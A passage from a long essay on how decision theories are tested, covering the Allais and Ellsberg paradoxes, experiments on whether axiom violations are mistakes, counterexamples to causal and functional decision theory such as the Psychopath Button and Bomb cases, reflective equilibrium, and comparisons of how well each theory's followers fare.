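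Howard Raiffa, a leading defender of Savage's approach, replied that he had run similar experiments in his classes. Students who at first broke the axioms obeyed them when he presented the problems in a different form. He concluded that people need to be taught how to deal with uncertainty. But if the form of the problem affects what people choose, it may also affect whether they regret breaking the axioms, and Raiffa would need a reason to prefer the form that favours the axioms. Ellsberg's evidence was no more rigorous, since he gathered it under "absolutely non-experimental conditions".

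### Telling a counterexample from a mistake

People can persist in a mistake. A gambler may go on believing that red is due after a run of black, even when someone explains that earlier spins don't affect the next one. So a defender of the axioms needn't give in to everyone who breaks them and stands by the choice, but she does need some way to distinguish these people from the gambler.

She could define rationality as obedience to the axioms. Every violation would then be irrational, but only in a sense that gives the violator no reason to care. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who helped found the theory, said more modestly that it is a norm for those who accept it. On this view, Savage made a mistake when he violated the sure-thing principle, because he had accepted it, but Allais, who had not accepted it, made no mistake. Allais objected that the question was which theory to accept.

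Guala finds a better answer in the debate itself, and calls it *normative falsification*. We have a rough, informal idea of sensible choice, which a formal theory such as expected utility theory tries to make precise. A choice counts against the theory if we can explain, at least roughly, why someone would make it, and the explanation is acceptable by the informal idea. The gambler's explanation is that past spins of the wheel affect the next one, which is false. Allais's view that certainty has value in itself may be wrong, but it isn't that kind of mistake.

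Morgenstern complained in 1979 that Allais had produced counterexamples without a theory to replace the one he attacked. Guala answers by distinguishing, much as Lakatos did, between refuting a theory and rejecting it, and holds that a sketch of a rival is enough for refutation. A real counterexample would refute a universal norm even without a sketch, but the sketch helps us tell real counterexamples from mistakes. It also supplies much of the failure model that dxu demanded of Ngo, because it shows where the theory goes wrong, such as near certainty or when the chances are unknown.

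### What Allais and Ellsberg had to offer

Allais had little more than a sketch of an alternative. He thought that people care about how widely a gamble's possible satisfactions are spread, as well as about their average. The spread was one of four "fundamental" factors in his account of choice under risk, which also had ten secondary ones. He set out his alternative at length about 25 years later.

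Ellsberg offered more than counterexamples, but few people knew it because his 1962 doctoral thesis stayed unpublished until 2001. Zappia (2016) examines the thesis in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Validation of Normative Propositions* and argues that Ellsberg deliberately challenged Savage on Savage's own terms. He admired Savage for proposing a norm that its readers could refute. He also saw that a counterexample alone would look like one more irrational choice, so he proposed a rule that people who deliberately violated the axioms could follow.

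Under this rule, an agent keeps in mind every set of probabilities that her information doesn't exclude. For each act, she finds the highest and lowest expected utility that these probabilities allow, and values the act at

α × highest + (1 − α) × lowest,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures her optimism. Suppose α is ¼ and the prize has a utility of 1. The chance of red is ⅓, so a bet on red is worth ⅓. The chance of black could be anything from 0 to ⅔, so a bet on black is worth ¼ × ⅔ + ¾ × 0 = ⅙. "Black or yellow" is worth ⅔. "Red or yellow" has a chance of between ⅓ and 1, so it is worth ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½. The agent therefore makes exactly the choices that Ellsberg observed, and she would do so for any α below ½.

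Unlike Savage, Ellsberg could not derive his rule from axioms. Decision theorists had no such derivation until 1989, when David Schmeidler published a theory in which an agent's probabilities for two exclusive events can add up to less than her probability that one or the other happens.

### Did the later rivals strengthen the objections?

The first well-developed rivals that fitted Allais's choices appeared around 1980. In John Quiggin's rank-dependent theory of 1982, the weight an agent gives to an outcome depends on its rank among the gamble's outcomes. Economists have mainly used theories of this kind to describe how people choose, but Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* defends a theory with a similar structure as an account of how they rationally should. She argues that agents may decide for themselves how much weight to give a gamble's worse outcomes relative to its better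 ones, just as they may decide how much to value each outcome.

On Buchak's theory, an agent values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by *r*(*p*). *p* is the probability of doing at least that well, and *r* expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is expected utility theory. Suppose instead that *r*(*p*) = *p*², and that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

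| Option | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

This agent chooses A and D. With the same utilities, an expected utility maximiser would choose B and D.

Choosing A and D conflicted with expected utility theory as much in 1952, before the rival theories appeared, as it did in 2013. If a reasonable person could make those choices, the theory was already wrong. But in 1952 one could suspect that anyone who gave up independence would have to give up more obvious principles as well. The original prospect theory of 1979 gave some support to this suspicion, because Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people discard dominated gambles before evaluating the rest. Without this assumption, their formula could favour a dominated gamble. Quiggin's theory satisfies both transitivity and stochastic dominance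 without it, which shows that someone can choose A and D and still meet all of Allais's conditions for rationality.

But a formula that fits a choice doesn't justify it, so Buchak needs her argument about attitudes to risk as well as her function *r* to defend A and D. Her theory doesn't help Ellsberg's violators either, at least as long as it gives each agent a single set of probabilities. Since *r* increases with probability, a preference for red over black still implies that P(red) > P(black), and the second preference still implies the opposite. The two paradoxes seem to need different solutions, so a rival theory that strengthens one objection may not strengthen the other.

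### Experiments on reflection

Savage and Ellsberg reported what they and their acquaintances decided on reflection. Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) and then Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) ran experiments to find out what other people decide. Subjects made their choices, then read arguments for and against the axioms they might have broken. This met Allais's demand that people hear both sides. According to Zappia, the experiments showed that people can remain averse to ambiguity after exposure to the theory. Guala adds that most subjects given informal arguments refused to revise their answers to Allais's problem, and that the quality and variety of the arguments strongly affected whether subjects revised them.

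The axioms fared better in a more recent experiment. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reversed the order by first showing 110 laboratory subjects six axioms, including transitivity, stochastic dominance and independence, stated as abstract rules. The subjects had a financial incentive to report which rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries. A subject whose choices broke a rule she had selected could revise the choices, withdraw her support for the rule, or leave both unchanged.

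Sixty percent of the subjects selected all six axioms, and the average subject selected about five. Many who then broke an axiom changed their lottery choices to fit it. In their 2019 working paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that most of the violations in their sample were mistakes. In the abstract of the published version, they claim only that many individuals want to follow the axioms and revise their choices to do so.

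The two designs may favour different answers. Slovic and Tversky's subjects had a concrete choice to defend before they considered any principle, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects approved a principle before they saw which choices it ruled out. Independence sounds harmless in the abstract, and Allais's example is meant to show that people may not realise what they are agreeing to when they accept it. The later subjects could withdraw their approval, but people may be reluctant to reject a rule they have just endorsed, just as they may be reluctant to admit that a recent choice was a mistake.

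Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse returned to the older question in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024). *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts their method with Nielsen and Rehbeck's. Humphrey and Kruse confront people directly, without first asking them to endorse abstract axioms. The 2026 paper notes that both methods involve some "education" or "preaching".

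### Reflection or pressure to agree?

That remark points to a serious objection. A subject who revises her choice may just have worked out what the experimenter wants, or may feel foolish for contradicting a rule that sounds authoritative. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, whose views Zappia compares with Ellsberg's, calls a choice irrational for a person if she would want to change it after seeing an analysis of it, which he describes as a matter of embarrassment. But people can be embarrassed into agreeing with almost anything, and their agreement may show less when the person explaining the axiom is more eminent.

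Nielsen and Rehbeck have a partial reply. They also offered their subjects six control rules, which no standard theory of rational choice requires. If people merely approved whatever an experimenter showed them, they should have approved these too. But 64.5% of subjects selected none of the six, and the average subject selected fewer than one. Subjects who scored higher on understanding were also more likely to select independence and less likely to select its control counterpart.

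So the subjects were discriminating between rules, which makes blind agreement an unlikely explanation. But they may have been recognising which rules sound respectable, and attentive people might be especially good at that. Researchers could distinguish this from real acceptance by giving some subjects an equally confident defence of choosing A and D and seeing whether they abandon independence just as readily.

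Gilboa suggests another reply. People are usually embarrassed to discover that they answered the same question differently because of its wording, but many who avoid Ellsberg's ambiguous bets don't change their minds after someone explains the sure-thing principle. If people changed their minds only because of pressure, we would expect them to give way in both cases. They give way more readily when the wording misled them, which suggests that people can use reflection to tell slips from considered choices, though perhaps imperfectly.

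The way an experimenter displays the lotteries could also matter. Savage repented after he had arranged the prizes in columns, which made the shared prize obvious. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* describes an experiment designed to test whether people are more likely to treat a violation as a mistake when they can easily see which prizes go with which events. If they are, a defender of the axioms may say that clearer displays improve reflection, and Allais may say that they bias it. Counting how many people repent won't settle that disagreement.

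The two sides also don't agree on when reflection is complete. A defender can say that people who still violate the axioms need to think longer, and a critic can say the same of Savage and his revision. Either side can discount any result unless both agree in advance on what the subjects will read and how long they will have.

### Is expected utility theory a norm at all?

So far, both sides have assumed that expected utility theory tells people how they ought to choose, and have argued about whether it is right. In *The normative decision theory in economics* (2019), the philosopher Magdalena Małecka argues that neither economists nor philosophers of economics have given an adequate reason for treating it as a norm.

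Małecka considers several reasons that might be given for calling the theory normative. One is that the axioms define what it is to be rational, but a definition tells us only which choices count as rational, not that we ought to make them. Another is that the theory is a standard for anyone who wants to be rational. But a theory of altruism is also a standard for anyone who wants to be altruistic, and we don't call it normative for that reason. A third is that people who violate the axioms may accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. Małecka thinks this shows that the theory can be useful to people with certain aims, as many theories can.

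She also rejects the phrase "normative falsification". Falsifying a theory means testing it against empirical data, she says, whereas Allais and his successors were comparing a theory with a notion of rationality they already held. That notion influenced which axioms they kept and which evidence they took seriously. But scientists' values often influence their theories this way without turning the theories into instructions about how to live.

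Małecka's point about the phrase is mostly verbal. Someone who accepts a principle and then finds a case in which she can't believe it has a reason to revise it, whatever we call the procedure. Małecka's main argument is harder to answer. A defender of the axioms could reply that people can't opt out of rationality as they can opt out of altruism, because anyone who wonders what to do already wants to choose well, but the defender would still have to show that choosing well means obeying these axioms, which Allais denied. Małecka expressly leaves aside the general question of whether people ought to be rational, so her argument undercuts the usual reasons for calling the theory a norm.

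Some of this does not apply to Savage's own claims, because they were modest. He wrote that he would mainly use his axioms "to police my own decision for consistency". Someone who accepts the axioms on reflection can use them this way without proving that they bind everyone else. But the axioms have no obvious authority over a person who reflects just as carefully and rejects them. Savage imagined such a person, who seldom makes mistakes in logic but would rather follow his own tastes than somebody's postulates, and admitted that he did not see how to really convert him.

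## Counterexamples and intuitive verdicts

Savage tested his axioms on himself and let other people judge for themselves, whereas philosophers more often expect everyone to share their verdict. They describe a decision problem, work out what a theory recommends, and invite the reader to agree that no sensible person would do that. If the recommendation seems clearly wrong, the problem is a counterexample and the theory loses support.

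An objection based on a counterexample needs only two premises: the theory recommends a certain act in the case, and that act would be wrong. A defender of the theory has to deny one of these premises, or at least show that we can't be sure of it.

CDT gained much of its following through this method. Many philosophers became causal decision theorists because EDT advises giving up smoking in the lesion case, which they found absurd.

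### Egan's attack on causal decision theory

Andy Egan was one of these converts. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005, final version 2007), he used the same method against CDT. He judged the resulting problems fatal and added, "I wish that I had another theory to offer in its place". He couldn't go back to EDT because he still thought the smoking case refuted it.

Egan states the difference between the two theories in terms of *dependency hypotheses*, which are hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Let K be such a hypothesis, P the agent's degree of belief and *v* the value of performing act A when K is true. The theories value A as follows, summing over every K:

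EDT: Σ P(K given A) × *v*(A and K)

CDT: Σ P(K) × *v*(A and K)

CDT therefore ignores whatever the act itself would reveal about K. This seems right in the smoking case, but Egan looked for cases in which it seems wrong.

In his Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but would much rather live with them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press. Egan gives no numbers, so suppose that pressing is worth +10 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and that refraining is worth 0. Paul thinks it 5% likely that he is a psychopath, but would think it 90% likely if he pressed. CDT uses the 5% and values pressing at

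0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = +4.5,

so it seems to recommend pressing. Given that he presses, however, the expected value is

0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × (−100) = −89.

Paul would be following advice that he expects to kill him as soon as he has taken it.

Egan's other main case is the Murder Lesion. Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a good shot and thinks she would probably hit if she fired. But most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that also ruins their aim at the critical moment. If Mary is 70% confident that she would hit, CDT values shooting at 4. If learning that she had fired would lower her confidence to 30%, the expected value given that she shoots is −4. Egan reports that some people have no clear intuition about Mary but that pretty much everyone thinks Paul would be irrational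 to press, and his argument needs only one successful case.

Egan also offers a principle behind these verdicts, that when there are two options it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He allows exceptions when the less likely outcome is good enough. He also explains why CDT violates this principle, since the same feature that gives the right answer about smoking gives the wrong answer about the button. So although Egan has no rival account, he has a good model of when CDT will fail, which is when an act is evidence about its own effects.

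The model also applies to time travel. Suppose someone with a time machine wants to save a document that was lost when the library of Alexandria burned. She knows that the fire happened and believes that nobody can change the past, so she should smuggle the document out beforehand. But if she hasn't settled on a plan, she may be confident that she would succeed if she tried to prevent the fire, because she has excellent equipment and plenty of help. CDT could then recommend trying to prevent the fire, even though she knows the attempt will fail.

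Readers responded differently to the lack of a replacement. The blog post *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008) concluded that we currently have no adequate formal version of the advice to do whatever is most likely to bring about the best results. On that reading, the advice still stands, and only our attempts to make it precise have failed. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, found Egan's cases compelling and built a new theory to fit them while staying as close as possible to CDT. His theory compares each act in each state with a benchmark for that state, and weights the differences by the probability of the state given the act.

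We can apply this to Paul by taking the average value of his two options as the benchmark. If he is a psychopath, the benchmark is −50, so pressing falls 50 short and refraining beats it by 50. If he isn't, the benchmark is 5, so pressing beats it by 5 and refraining falls 5 short. Pressing scores 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 5 = −44.5. Refraining can't score below −5, so Paul should refrain. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes beats the benchmark by $500 whatever the opaque box contains, so Wedgwood's agent still takes both.

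Wedgwood designed his theory to accommodate the Psychopath Button, so the case does less to support his theory than a fresh case would.

### Deliberating before choosing

Paul can hold both the 5% and the 90% only if he thinks he is unlikely to press. If he presses with probability *x*, the probability that he is a psychopath must be at least 0.9*x*, so *x* can be at most 0.05 / 0.9, or about 5.6%. If *x* is 5%, he must think there is only about a 0.5% chance that he is a psychopath given that he refrains.

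Now CDT favours pressing, so Paul becomes more inclined to press. But this inclination is bad news about what kind of person he is. If *q* is his current probability of being a psychopath, CDT values pressing at

10 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q* = 10 − 110*q*,

which falls to zero when *q* is 1/11, or about 9%. Paul reaches that point when he thinks himself a little under 10% likely to press. If he leaned any further towards pressing, refraining would look better and he would lean back.

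James Joyce (2012) uses this process to defend CDT. He argues that Paul should not act on the +4.5, because Paul can get better evidence about the effects of pressing just by noticing how his deliberation is going. Paul should keep revising his beliefs until they settle, and only then choose. In Joyce's version of the Murder Lesion, shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −30 with it, so the agent's beliefs settle when she thinks it 25% likely that she has the lesion. Shooting and not shooting then have equal expected value, so CDT permits either.

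Frank Arntzenius also has the agent deliberate until she reaches equilibrium, but he holds that she ends with a "mixed" decision. In Paul's case, this would put a little under 10% on pressing and the rest on refraining. Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius and David Wallace's proposal depends in many of the cases on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal. Wolfgang Schwarz says CDT implies that a rational agent in Paul's position should become undecided about pressing and unsure whether he is a psychopath, not that he would decide to press.

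Other defenders also deny that CDT gives the advice Egan attributes to it. In *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, John Cantwell argues that Egan rejects CDT's evaluation by describing a situation inconsistent with the one CDT evaluated. In the Button case, Egan pictures a Paul who has pressed and is probably a psychopath, whereas CDT's +4.5 applies to a Paul who probably isn't one and probably won't press. Cantwell grants that CDT can recommend acts that look worse once the agent has decided on them. Brad Armendt, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, holds that the Murder Lesion and similar problems are not counterexamples.

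These replies meet part of Egan's objection. Joyce's reason for ignoring the initial +4.5 is good and not ad hoc, since anyone should use relevant evidence that is freely available. But most people think that Paul *ought* to refrain, not merely that he may. If Paul settles into equilibrium and then presses, he will still expect to die. Someone who finds pressing clearly wrong will probably object to a theory that permits it as well as to one that requires it.

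### Pressing the button

The philosopher Arif Ahmed instead rejects the intuition. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he argues that if familiar cases like Newcomb's problem don't refute CDT, Egan's don't either, because a two-boxer already accepts an act that is strong evidence of a bad result. Egan's defenders can reply that the two-boxer, after taking both boxes, still believes she would have done worse by taking one, whereas Paul, after pressing the button, believes he would have done better by refraining.

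Ahmed's second argument, in *Push the Button* (2012), is that if intuition is right about the Psychopath Button, then preferences must violate transitivity in another case, which is untenable. A small change to Paul's situation shows how this can happen. Add a second button that does exactly what the first does but also gives Paul an electric shock, which lowers his utility by 1. Suppose psychopaths can't stand shocks, so if Paul pressed the second button, he would think it only 1% likely that he was a psychopath.

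| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath | Expected value given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First button | −100 | +10 | −89 |
| Second button | −101 | +9 | +7.9 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning that made pressing the first button look foolish implies that Paul should prefer refraining to pressing the first button, and pressing the second button to refraining. But the first button is better than the second by 1 whether or not Paul is a psychopath, and he can't change whether he is one, so a causal decision theorist will say that he should prefer the first to the second, which makes his preferences circular.

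EDT avoids the circle by ranking the second button above the first. The causal decision theorist can't easily do this, because her argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes also relies on one act being better than the other whatever the facts are. So she can't simply accept Egan's verdict and keep that argument. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants both, but not for a critic who is willing to give up the argument for two-boxing.

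Joyce, Arntzenius and Ahmed could have made these same replies if Egan had offered a complete rival theory. Joyce and Arntzenius deny that CDT, correctly applied, simply tells Paul to press, and Ahmed denies that pressing is wrong. Ahmed's argument about transitivity does challenge rival theories, but only those that agree with Egan's verdict, whoever proposed them.

Ahmed does not object to counterexamples as such, and he offers one of his own in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. In it, Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition P.

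| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is better whether P is true or false, and Suzie can't affect the past, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But P says that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she is certain to lose $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she is certain to win $1. Ahmed considers CDT's advice plainly wrong and concludes from this one case that the theory is refuted, without first showing that another theory is better. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, however, defends CDT against Egan's case and concludes that the theory needs no modification, restriction or rejection.

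### The bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher Will MacAskill used the same method against FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In his Bomb case, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note telling you that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, have a happy life ahead of you, and will never face another predictor.

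CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking Left. According to FDT, if your decision procedure returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100. MacAskill thinks this recommendation is much more implausible than even the worst ones from CDT and EDT.

MacAskill supports the verdict with a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. When a decision-maker is certain which state she is in and what each act would give her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. We don't need a theory of choice under uncertainty here, because she has no uncertainty. A critic might object that nobody should ever be completely certain about the contents of a box, but MacAskill replies that we could replace the principle with a similar one for near-certainty.

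The AI researcher Abram Demski replied that we should evaluate the choice before the bomb is seen. An agent disposed to take Left has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of facing a bomb. If she does face one and complains, she is like a gambler who loses a bet at those odds and calls it a bad bet. On Demski's view, the initial chances are part of the decision problem. CDT and EDT treat Bomb as equivalent to a plain choice between a deadly box and a $100 fee, but FDT treats the two as very different. Game theorists draw a related distinction between the plan that is best as a whole and the plan that is best from every point one might reach.

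The comparison with the gambler breaks down because he can't take back his bet, whereas the agent in front of the boxes can still pay $100 and live. Demski can say that a willingness to pay leads the predictor to plant bombs, and that is a good reason to wish one had been the sort of agent who takes Left. But the two sides dispute whether it is also a reason to take Left now, much as they dispute whether someone who would have liked to bind herself to one-boxing should one-box. So Guaranteed Payoffs is not neutral between them, as Demski points out. Still, most people who imagine standing in front of the bomb will find that principle far more obvious than the view that they should evaluate their options as they stood before they saw the bomb.

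MacAskill also objects that FDT lets a tiny physical change reverse its advice. He describes a series of Newcomb problems in which the process that fills the box begins as a mindless cause, like a lesion, and gradually becomes more like a predictor who models the agent. FDT recommends taking two boxes at the start of the series and one at the end, so its advice must switch somewhere in between. Demski answers that every theory has such thresholds, because a slight improvement to an option worth 0.999 can make it better than one worth 1. In his example, though, the options are almost equally good at the threshold, so the choice hardly matters. In MacAskill's series, the value of one-boxing could jump by nearly a million dollars. A follower of FDT might smooth out the jump by gradually becoming more confident that the process contains a copy of her decision procedure.

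### Reflective equilibrium and the theory of application

Philosophers commonly justify this use of cases by appealing to *reflective equilibrium*, in which we adjust principles and judgements about cases to each other until they agree. Nelson Goodman proposed the method for logic, and John Rawls made it famous in ethics. Brun (2009) sets out how it works for decision theory in *Wer hat ein Problem mit irrationalen Präferenzen?* ("Who has a problem with irrational preferences?"). We begin with judgements about which decisions are rational, some of them firmer than others, and look for principles that imply them. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, we revise whichever we are more willing to give up, and repeat the process. Savage gave up a judgement to keep a principle when he corrected his answer to Allais.

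This describes *narrow* reflective equilibrium. The *wide* version also requires agreement with background theories, such as probability theory and the theory of action. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected that gamblers would count as justified in believing that red is "due" if they brought that belief into agreement with some equally bad principle. Brun replies that this objection works only against the narrow version, because the gamblers' principle conflicts with probability theory.

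Following Catherine Elgin, he also holds that we may give up any one of our starting judgements but not all of them at once. A theory on which our judgements about rational choice were generally false would no longer be a theory of rational choice. For example, a theory that ranked options by how easy they were to bring about would be a theory of convenience.

Brun points out that no case can test a formal theory by itself, because the formulas contain letters for options but don't specify what counts as an option or when two options are the same. Suppose a host offers Alf two pieces of fruit and says he will eat the one Alf leaves. Alf picks a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one. His preferences go in a circle if the options are just pieces of fruit, but not if taking the large apple and leaving an orange is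 a different option from taking the large apple and leaving a small one.

We therefore need a *theory of application*, a set of rules for translating a situation into the formalism, before we can say whether Alf is irrational, the theory is mistaken, or neither. The rules also stop defenders from redescribing the options however they like.

Much of the argument over Egan's cases is about application in this sense. CDT's formula uses the agent's unconditional degrees of belief but doesn't specify when to measure them. Egan uses the ones Paul has at the start, and Joyce uses the ones he has after deliberating. The dispute over Bomb is partly of the same kind, since MacAskill and Demski disagree about whether the predictor's past accuracy still belongs in the problem. A critic who wants a counterexample to succeed should therefore first settle the rules for applying the theory, or show that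 it gives bad advice under every reasonable version of them. She can do either without proposing a rival theory.

Reflective equilibrium doesn't determine how many judgements a theory may overturn. Brun thinks the answer depends on substantive claims about rationality and on what we want from the theory. Someone who wants a mathematical theory, for instance, has a reason to give up judgements that resist mathematical treatment. Different people might therefore reach different equilibria from the same cases. Brun also admits that nobody has adequately explained the metaphor of an equilibrium.

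### Is a verdict more than the reasons behind it?

Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2026 that this method gives verdicts a role they can't fill. He imagines a clever friend who plays a new dice game at a casino. The friend hasn't worked out the odds, but it seems obvious to him that he should play, so he concludes that the winning outcomes must be more probable. The friend has it backwards, since his probabilities should tell him whether to play. DiGiovanni thinks that decision theorists make the same mistake when they start from a strong feeling about a case and choose a theory to match. His argument runs roughly as follows:

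1. The verdict that I should choose A is just the claim that I have decisive reasons to choose A.
2. So if the verdict justifies anything, its support must come from those reasons.
3. Therefore, the verdict adds no direct support of its own.

Verdicts can still help us find reasons. DiGiovanni shares the common intuition that one should smoke in the smoking case, and traces it to the thought that one shouldn't choose acts merely to get good news. He also thinks one should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy of oneself. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The reason to cooperate seems to be that the copy is logically guaranteed to do the same, but acting on that reason sounds a lot like choosing an act for the news it brings. Someone who fits a theory to both verdicts might adopt FDT,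 on which she *is* her decision procedure wherever it runs. DiGiovanni objects that she should first have independent grounds to think she is an algorithm and not just a human being.

He makes a similar complaint about expected utility theory. Suppose a stranger credibly offers you a tiny chance of an astronomically large benefit in exchange for your money. People who are sure they shouldn't pay sometimes conclude that utility must have an upper limit. But utilities are supposed to represent how much we value outcomes, so we should ask whether a utopia really is less than a trillion times better than saving a life, rather than choose a limit that justifies keeping the money.

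One objection is that reasons need further reasons to justify them, without end. DiGiovanni answers that some reasons are compelling in themselves, though still fallible. Even if none are, and reasons support one another by fitting together, he thinks a verdict can't add to that support, because it is only a claim about what the reasons support.

Another objection is that a strong verdict may reflect good reasons that we can't yet put into words. DiGiovanni accepts that a verdict could then count as evidence, as a prediction of what we would conclude after more thought. But we trust such predictions when the person has had plenty of feedback on similar questions or has a good record, and he knows of no such record for verdicts about hard decision problems. He would change his mind if well-designed studies found one.

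A commenter added, in support of DiGiovanni, that people's intuitions differ, so if verdicts justify theories directly, there may be no single truth about how one ought to choose. The commenter thought this possible but unlikely, and didn't want a method that assumed it from the start. Brun would say that the method permits several equilibria but not just any, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

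DiGiovanni's argument weakens counterexamples less than it may seem to. A verdict can be evidence that a theory has missed some reason even if the verdict is not itself a reason, just as a doctor's diagnosis can be excellent evidence of what caused an illness without being one of the causes. DiGiovanni allows this in principle. He doubts that verdicts are reliable evidence, but principles that seem compelling in themselves are open to the same doubt. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects, for example, broke axioms they had endorsed. DiGiovanni replies that intuitions about reasons aren't predictions, so it makes no sense to ask how reliable they are. But a person who finds a principle compelling may not have thought of the cases it covers, and may withdraw her support when she sees them.

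Egan and MacAskill both gave reasons for their verdicts. DiGiovanni's example of a compelling reason is that one should prefer A to B if A would certainly cause better consequences, which is nearly the same as Guaranteed Payoffs. He could therefore count Bomb as a serious problem for FDT without giving the horror of taking Left any independent weight. His argument is most damaging to a critic who feels that a recommendation is absurd but, after looking hard, can't find a reason to reject it.

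### How far experts disagree

If verdicts are evidence, it matters how often people agree on them. Robert Nozick reported in 1969 that nearly everyone he asked about Newcomb's problem found the answer obvious, but they divided almost evenly over what it was. Professional philosophers are still divided. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.0% of respondents accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31.2% towards taking one. The rest gave some other answer or took no side.

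These figures limit how far we can trust such verdicts. If one of the two answers is correct, at most 39.0 / (39.0 + 31.2), or about 56%, of the philosophers who took a side were right. On this problem, a philosopher's verdict is at best slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Specialists in decision theory favour two boxes more strongly than other philosophers do. They may understand the problem better, but many of them learned the subject from causal decision theorists, so we can't treat their answers as independent observations.

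However, Newcomb's problem is famous because people disagree about it, so it is a poor guide to verdicts on other cases. Hardly anyone thinks the walker in the first example should leave her umbrella at home when rain is certain and carrying it is only a slight nuisance. The survey also recorded considered positions, not first reactions, and many respondents had probably derived their answers from a theory they already held. It did not include the Psychopath Button or Bomb. For the Button, we have Egan's impression from talking to colleagues that pretty much everyone shares his verdict. Ahmed has since argued in print for pressing the button.

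## Comparing how well each theory's followers do

Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational in Newcomb's problem, but they agree that one-boxers end up with more money on average. One-boxers have long asked two-boxers, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" When the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

The question assumes that, in general, the better decision theory is the one whose followers get more of what they want. Critics have good reason to like this standard because they can apply it with arithmetic, without persuading anyone that a recommendation feels absurd, and because the agents' own desires determine what counts as doing well.

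### The two-boxers' reply

Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered the question in 1978, as did David Lewis in his 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* They accepted that one-boxers get rich, but said that the predictor rewards irrationality. If someone pays people to choose foolishly, foolish people will do well, and their wealth won't show that they chose wisely. Lewis also pointed out that the two-boxers never had a million to win, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. If they had left the $1,000 behind, they would have got nothing.

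Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad theory. They imagine a predictor who makes people rich only if they always choose whichever act comes first in alphabetical order. We can dismiss that success because we already know that the alphabetical rule does badly on almost every other problem. But the two sides dispute whether one-boxing is irrational, so two-boxers can't assume that it is in order to dismiss one-boxers' winnings.

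Lewis's point about the empty boxes is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't assume that one-boxing is irrational. If one investor inherits a million dollars and loses a tenth of it, while another inherits a thousand and doubles it, the first is much richer, but we would rather take advice from the second. Similarly, 99% of one-boxers choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and take the smaller sum, while 99% of two-boxers choose between nothing and $1,000 and take the larger.

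In 2019 the philosopher Ian Wells built on this, arguing that the comparison counts against CDT only if both groups had the same opportunities, which they don't in Newcomb's problem. He then described another problem in which, he argued, followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT despite having the same opportunities. Arif Ahmed defended EDT the following year, denying that Wells had described such a problem.

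A case that Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT shows what such a comparison involves. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he sent her a certain letter. He sends the letter if and only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. The letter explains all this. A follower of EDT pays, because paying would prove that her house is sound. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because paying can't get rid of termites.

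Suppose that 1% of houses have termites, whichever theory the owner follows, and that the predictor never errs.

| | Follower of EDT | Follower of CDT or FDT |
|---|---|---|
| House has termites | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| House has no termites | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |
| Average loss of people who get the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss of everyone | $10,990 | $10,000 |

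The owners had the same opportunities, in the sense that their houses were equally likely to be sound. EDT's followers lose $990 more on average, and their payments never save a house. But if we count only people who have received the letter, EDT's followers seem to do much better. So we have to decide which owners to count before we can say whose followers are richer.

### Greene's success-first approach

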